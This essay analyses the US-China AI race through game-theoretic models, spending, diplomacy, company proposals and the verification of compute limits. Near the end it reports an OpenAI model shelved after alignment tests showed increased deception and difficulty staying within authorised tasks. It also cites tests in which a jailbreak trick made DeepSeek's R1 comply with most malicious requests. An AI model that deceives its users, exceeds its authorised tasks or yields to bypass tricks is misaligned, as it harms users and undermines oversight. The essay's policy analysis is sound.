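The spending gap could make the AI race safer or more dangerous. A long American lead would let the leading developers slow down for safety work without a Chinese rival overtaking them. But the measures that protect the lead, such as export controls, may make China more determined to catch up. Even with a long lead over China, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another, and they are probably closer to one another than to any Chinese developer.

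### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that later research on AI races often cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would hurt every team.

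Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The second team can therefore:

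- overtake, which is worth about s − D, the chance that its own AI works; or
- stay behind, which is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.

Overtaking is better if s − D is more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s being more than D ÷ e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.6, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, and staying behind only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader would then have to cut its safety level to get back in front. The cuts end when the leader reaches 0.4, because overtaking and staying behind are then both worth 0.2 to the second team.

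| Lead (D) | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 0.5 and hostility is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

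### How much safety can a few months buy?

In this model, the lead is a fraction of the delay that complete safety work would cause. If that work took 20 months, a four-month lead would be 0.2. Nobody knows how long it would take, so the table shows the leader's safety level under two guesses, with hostility at 0.5. Most estimates put American models four to nine months ahead, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of up to 24 months by 2028.

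| American lead | If complete safety takes 20 months | If it takes 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 9 months | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 24 months | 1 | 0.8 |

If America's extra spending lengthens its lead, the leading developer has more room for safety, but the benefit is smaller if the same policies raise hostility. Suppose strict export controls lengthened the lead from four months to six, raising D from 0.2 to 0.3. If hostility also rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's maximum safety level would stay at 0.4. If hostility rose to 1, the maximum safety level would fall to 0.3.

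A longer lead could also change how the follower behaves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced for money. In each round, choosing "Safe" moved a player one step forward, while choosing "Unsafe" moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

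The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, and players who were ahead less often.

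The result about falling behind is fairly weak. In the main analysis of 338 participants, it was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their risks endanger everyone. Still, it suggests that a wider American lead could make American developers safer and Chinese ones more reckless.

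### The closest rivals are American

Judging by the models they released this autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably within a few months of one another, although public releases don't show what each company has in its laboratory.

The formula also allows a comparison of the two races. Suppose complete safety takes 20 months and the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival, so D is 0.05. If hostility between the two is 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2. It could maintain the same level with a four-month lead over a Chinese rival and hostility of 1. With these leads, the American race is more dangerous if hostility between American companies is more than a quarter of the hostility between the two countries.

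American spending probably makes the domestic race closer. Investors can afford to support several frontier developers, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If there were only enough money for one developer, that developer would have no close American rival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the potential losses from such a race. The paper models three American developers that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on more capable AI. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

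| | Developers race | One rule limits everyone's research |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

The model also shows why the developers hurry. Under a common rule, they would accept a month's delay if it cut the total danger by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer accepts the delay only if it cuts the danger by about 8.3 points. Each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required cut to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing customers to a rival. Gan chose the strength of this fear to make the developers race at the assumed speed, so the calculation shows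 how strong the commercial pressure would have to be, not how strong it is.

If one company slowed down alone, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

Leaders of two of these companies have said they would rather slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

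### Where the race model fits badly

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their safety level once, and under this assumption secrecy can lower the risk of disaster. If two teams have hostility of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 83% when both know both teams' capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners.

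Information can have the opposite effect if rivals can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither takes the technology beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. But when the companies only partly trust each other, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

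This matters for the United States and China because neither can easily see what the other's companies have built but not released. Fudenberg and Koh's model describes companies, but they note that it may also apply to countries.

The real contest may also have no finish line. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly implies one side will win for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a contest between two companies that can continue indefinitely. In the model, knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI has moved ahead of it. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, each holds back in its own interest, without any agreement. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

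That encouraging result holds only if both companies agree on how dangerous the technology is, and experts disagree widely about that. If ten developers could build a risky system and nine thought it too dangerous, the tenth might still build it.

Copying affects both the lead (D) and the hostility (e) in the original model. If Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, the American lead shrinks. But there is also less reason for hostility, because losing matters less when the loser will soon have something similar. If D and e both halved, the leader could take exactly as much care over safety as before.

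Open models could reduce the pressure further. In Gan's model, developers that published all their discoveries immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. But open-weight releases usually leave out the training code and data, and American companies keep most of their best research private.

The original model also counts only the winner's safety. A developer that never takes the lead can still do harm by releasing a powerful model that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites CAISI tests in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Most people who download a model mean no harm, but the results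 suggest that the follower's carelessness matters even if the leader stays ahead.

### Would a large American lead buy time?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence partly for the sake of safety. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country give up some of its advantage to spend extra time making the technology safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

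Amodei's case for speed limits on frontier AI is similar. As Rhodium Group explains this view, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if it slows China down too. Anthropic adds that governments may be reluctant to regulate AI if they fear falling behind, and that companies in a close race will feel more pressure to skip tests.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the plan would work. They raise several problems:

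- The US government would have to want to spend its lead on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.
- China might not wait for the United States to finish. A government that feared permanent inferiority could attack first, although both countries have nuclear weapons and few leaders take superintelligence seriously enough yet.
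- China would have to accept American rules afterwards, or the United States would have to force it to.
- A government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens.

The first and most immediate problem is that the formula gives the highest level of safety a leader can choose and still stay ahead, and a real leader might choose less. Even a company that wanted to be careful would be limited by its American rivals. If Anthropic were 12 months ahead of Moonshot but one month ahead of OpenAI, it could spend only one month on safety before OpenAI caught up. A lead over China would therefore allow more time for safety only if the American companies also agreed, or were forced by law, to stop racing one another.

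Being ahead of China hasn't stopped American companies from using the race to argue against regulation either. In 2024, when American developers were ahead, California was considering SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. A company that dislikes a safety rule can make this argument however large the American lead is.

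The lead still has some value, because a longer one would let the government slow American companies down, if it wanted to, with less risk of falling behind. The case for a large lead is therefore much stronger if the lead is part of a plan to regulate American companies than if it replaces one.

### Is the race a story that Americans tell?

Rendall and colleagues think the idea of a race to superintelligence comes mainly from Americans. Transformer describes how the technology industry has used that idea. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in its argument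 for looser copyright rules.

Anthropic and Nvidia both argue that the United States must beat China, but Anthropic favors restricting chip exports to do so and Nvidia favors selling the chips. Companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims about China against what China is doing, though those interests don't make the claims false.

The Chinese government seems focused on practical uses of AI. At Davos, the Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out that the government's AI+ plan mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said officials understand the importance of both but emphasize spreading AI through the economy more. Transformer notes that Beijing hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues write that neither country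 has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race.

Other analysts think this picture is out of date. Part of the disagreement is about translation, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "general-purpose AI" was a fair reading in 2017 but no longer is, because the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats the term separately from general-purpose large models. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further, arguing that the state wants both AGI and widespread use of AI and believes each helps the other.

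Chinese companies' goals can differ from the government's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers because they talk about AGI. But The Wire China cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as evidence that Chinese laboratories care about the frontier, whatever the government emphasises. Both can be true, since a company can want the best model without expecting it to transform history.

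The evidence therefore suggests that China has no crash programme to build AGI, or at least none visible to outsiders. That weakens the case for an American one, such as the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. The evidence does much less to show that competition is safe, because Moonshot and OpenAI could both shorten their safety tests to win customers even if neither government believed in AGI.

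### Could the story come true?

If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI would give its first owner lasting power, they would have a much stronger reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and holding back. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper sets the safety level of countries that race at 0.85.

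In a simplified version of the model, two equally matched countries that both hold back each have a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5W. A country that raced alone could expect at most 0.85, even if racing guaranteed victory, so racing can be worthwhile only if W is more than 0.3.

The country that is behind has reason to race at a lower value of W. If it has a 30% chance of winning when both hold back, racing could become worthwhile once W passes about 0.21. For the leader, with a 70% chance, W would have to pass 0.5.

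Chinese planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use profitably without inventing them. If they think W is 0.1, they have no reason to race for AGI. If they came to think it was 0.8, holding back would be worth 0.44 to a country with a 30% chance of winning, and racing would be worth 0.51 if it raised that chance to 50%.

American behaviour could influence Chinese beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticise the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If China would otherwise have held back, American racing could cause the competition the United States feared.

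Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes a similar argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He thinks American export controls and the belief that AGI will be decisive are turning the race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. He warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips, and that either government might consider attacking the other's data centres. This is speculative, but it is one way a longer American lead could be dangerous even if American companies used it carefully.

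Talk of a race may already be making safety work harder in China. The White House published its Action Plan a few days before a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, undercut people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

It's harder to show that American pressure has changed Chinese strategy. Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the 2022 controls, so the controls didn't create its wish for independence. In 2025 Alibaba's Wu called superintelligence the ultimate goal, but he may have been responding to better models rather than American speeches. The evidence would be stronger if, soon after a major American restriction, Beijing pooled the country's best chips in a state project or ordered DeepSeek and Moonshot to keep their best models secret.

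### Do debts and contracts push models out early?

American developers have promised to spend far more than they earn, which could make it harder for them to delay a profitable model.

Large bills don't by themselves make a delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month after running costs. Three more months of safety tests would cost the developer $1.5 billion, whether it owed its suppliers $10 billion or $100 billion. The bills matter if the company is running out of money and needs the new model to pay them or to attract more investment.

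Debt can also encourage a company to take risks at its lenders' expense. Suppose a developer is worth $110 billion and owes $100 billion. If it tests its model thoroughly, its shareholders keep the remaining $10 billion. If it hurries, it has an 80% chance of being worth $125 billion and a 20% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $40 billion. Its average value falls to $108 billion, but the shareholders' average share rises to $20 billion because the lenders would bear most of the loss from an accident.

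OpenAI and Anthropic aren't close to that position. Investors value them at hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of their obligations are contracts for future computing power. The temptation would be greater after a crash, because their shares would be worth less but their contracts would still require payment. A crash would leave them with less money to train new models, so it could slow the race while making each release riskier.

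Google and Meta face less of this pressure because advertising covers many of their costs. Chinese developers may face more of it than their modest spending suggests. They depend on selling shares, and a successful release helps them attract investors. Moonshot's valuation reached $50 billion the month after it released Kimi K3.

The best-known recent delay points the other way. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI held it back even though the company was making heavy losses.

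The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Business customers also have little use for a model that deceives them or ignores its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait. Waiting would be harder if customers loved a model that could also help criminals make weapons or break into computer systems. A company under financial pressure might release such a model with weak safeguards.

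One shelved model doesn't show how often companies make the opposite choice, because outsiders rarely learn when a developer shortens or skips tests. Researchers could look for effects of financial pressure by comparing how long each company tests its models before and after it signs large contracts or lists its shares. They would need to know when each model finished training, but companies don't usually publish those dates.

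## Could the two countries agree to slow down?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to keep talking about its dangers and to warn each other about accidents. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

Warnings and safety tests require little sacrifice from either side, but an agreement to slow down would require American companies to give up a lead that their investors are paying for and Beijing to stop trying to catch up. Each government would also need a way to monitor the other's data centres.

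### What Trump and Xi agreed

The May talks on AI ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials then planned a separate dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo expected the two sides to look for basic shared terms, such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The two sides held the first session just before the Washington summit (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

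Trump was meanwhile playing down any result. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). That seems at odds with what Xi said at the White House the same day, that AI must stay "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

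The two governments published slightly different accounts of what the summit achieved. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
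| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for reporting incidents | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not on the list |

The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The American name for the dialogue therefore doesn't limit it to AI that surpasses people. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces will conclude as soon as possible. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) that the summit mattered mainly because it created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

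Trump went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account of their meeting, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

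The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the narrow rule but probably break the broad one. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

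Washington announced new restrictions on chips and overseas computing power three days before the meeting, and they took effect on the day itself. Bessent saw no contradiction, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

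### What the companies propose

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

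They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gave the two words that actually came next probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Its perplexity would be

1 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.125) = 4,

which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

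Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer at the limit could keep making its models more capable.

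Amodei would rely on law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that independent testers check each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed. He thinks tougher rules may be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

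His plan for other countries starts with democracies, which would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and deny chips to their adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will. China would therefore face tighter export controls first and be invited to join later.

### What would ordinary safety rules cost?

American opponents of regulation often say that safety rules would hand the race to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from 2025, estimates that ordinary rules would cost the United States only 1–2% of its advantage in computing power. The estimate has four steps:

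1. Two non-profit organisations that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $20 million a year between them. A large company might pay $25 million for the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI laboratories said that extra staff, complexity and delay would cost much more than the tests. The essay therefore multiplies the figure by ten, to 1%.
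4. The next round of rules, such as independent audits and ways to check where chips are, might add another 1%.

If America had ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% increase in its training costs would reduce its effective lead to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 times. The essay also treats a tenfold lead as worth one to two years, so the time lost would be log₁₀(1 + fractional cost increase) × 12 to 24 months.

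| Extra training cost | Lead in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4–7 months |

Even if the estimate is five times too low, the time lost is a few weeks. The essay argues that export controls matter far more. It cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales.

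Safety rules might also help the United States. Laboratories that protect their models from thieves also protect them from Chinese spies, and technology for locating chips would help catch smugglers.

The third step is the weak one, because it turns delay into a percentage of training costs. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it went about a month without its planned release. If the American lead in models is four months, that is a quarter of the lead. The loss is smaller if the developer keeps training its next model while it tests the last one, as it normally could. The loss would be larger under a rule that also restricted how a company used an unreleased model, for example in AI research.

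The essay is already partly out of date. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But the essay's 1–2% figure covers tests, audits and disclosure, not a pause. In Gan's model, a shared limit on research added 51 months, far more than any estimate of the American lead.

### Can America slow down alone?

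Whether Amodei is right that the United States can pace itself only if China slows down too depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

Suppose American models are six months of progress ahead, and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. If export controls cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of full speed, the lead lasts two years. If both countries work at half speed, the lead stays at six months. The claim is therefore right about a slowdown that lasts for years, but not about a three-month delay for safety tests, because the lead is longer than the delay.

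The example also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Chinese developers learn from American research and probably from the answers of American models, so they might slow down if American companies did. Nobody has been able to test this, because American companies have never stopped.

Washington can slow Chinese companies with export controls, which don't need Beijing's consent, or with an agreement, which does, but the controls make an agreement harder to reach. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times. Washington did tighten them two months later. An American negotiator who asks Beijing for restraint now has to explain why the request isn't another way of keeping China behind.

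Beijing would have reason to be suspicious even without the controls, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries slowed down equally. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese leader who believed him could hardly accept a permanent gap. A leader who thought AI would spread like electricity might accept the gap, but would also see less need for an agreement.

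### Who would have to keep the promise?

American companies have made spending commitments that assume rapid growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Paying its roughly $895 billion of commitments evenly over ten years would take about $90 billion a year. If a limit froze its revenue, it would be about $22 billion short each year before paying any staff.

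A limit on new models would hurt the American way of funding AI more than the Chinese one. Companies could still increase revenue by using their chips to serve more customers with existing models, but American developers charge high prices because their models are the best. Under a shared limit, cheaper rivals would eventually catch up, including Chinese models that anyone can download. Alibaba and Tencent would lose less because selling models brings in only a small part of their income.

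Developers might still gain if they could all stop paying for ever larger training runs, but Nvidia and the landlords who borrowed to build data centers for a single tenant would not. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can also break antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's permission, and Trump has said he opposes strong regulation.

The US government can act quickly in an emergency involving one company. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to switch off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. But a limit lasting years would probably need a law from Congress, because without one the companies could go back on it when their investors became impatient.

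In theory, Beijing could enforce a slowdown more easily than Washington could. Its regulators already decide which public chatbots may launch, and it could, without a vote or much public argument, tell a handful of companies to stop training larger models. But private investors pay for most of those models, and start-ups such as Moonshot rely on impressive releases to attract funding. Local governments also pay rewards for new models, so Beijing would have to restrain those governments too.

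China also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic can switch Mythos off, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, will keep running on other people's computers whatever the two governments agree. An agreement could cover only later models, and Moonshot would have to give up the openness that wins it customers abroad.

Open models make one kind of checking easier. American and British government testers have examined DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models without much help from either company. Chinese officials can't download a closed American model, and neither country can test a model that the other hasn't released.

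### Could each side check?

A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check than one on ability, because inspectors can't measure a model's perplexity from outside the laboratory. Large data centres are visible because they need substations, cooling equipment and a lot of land, and Everlyn and colleagues have already tracked many of China's.

Verifying an agreement would still be hard. Liang thinks one of the largest models needs 50,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they would draw 100 megawatts, about 0.4% of China's data-centre capacity. Even if inspectors knew China's total capacity to within 5%, they could be off by 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power 12 groups of chips that size. Published estimates of the total differ by far more than 5%.

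Inspectors who found a data center would still need to know how its chips were being used, because the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. That would require access to the site, records of what the chips had done, or chips that reported their own location and use. Astral Codex Ten calls such tracking a key technology for monitoring an international pause. Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to distrust a tracking device in an American chip, and American companies wouldn't want foreign inspectors near their best models.

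Rented chips make the count less useful. Chinese companies can train models in Malaysia, where an inspector might find the chips without learning whose models were running on them. Washington should learn more about large customers like these from the November licensing rule, but the rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to move the work home, where Washington can see less. Smuggled chips would be the natural choice for a secret project, since they are missing from the official sales figures.

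The way each country pays for AI affects what the other can see. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta publish their capital spending every quarter, and American developers have to apply for permits and grid connections. ByteDance, which may be China's biggest spender, publishes no accounts. Beijing could learn a lot about an American build-up from public documents, while Washington would depend more on satellites, spies and Chinese cooperation.

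A limit on computing power would also need regular updates, because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. Three improvements as large as Moonshot's 25% gain in training efficiency would nearly double what developers could do with a fixed amount of computing power (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

Counting chips is easiest while Chinese developers depend on foreign ones, because Nvidia and TSMC know roughly how many they have made and sold. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as China tries to build its own supply. As Huawei and SMIC produce more chips, Washington can learn less from sales records, and any agreement would depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.
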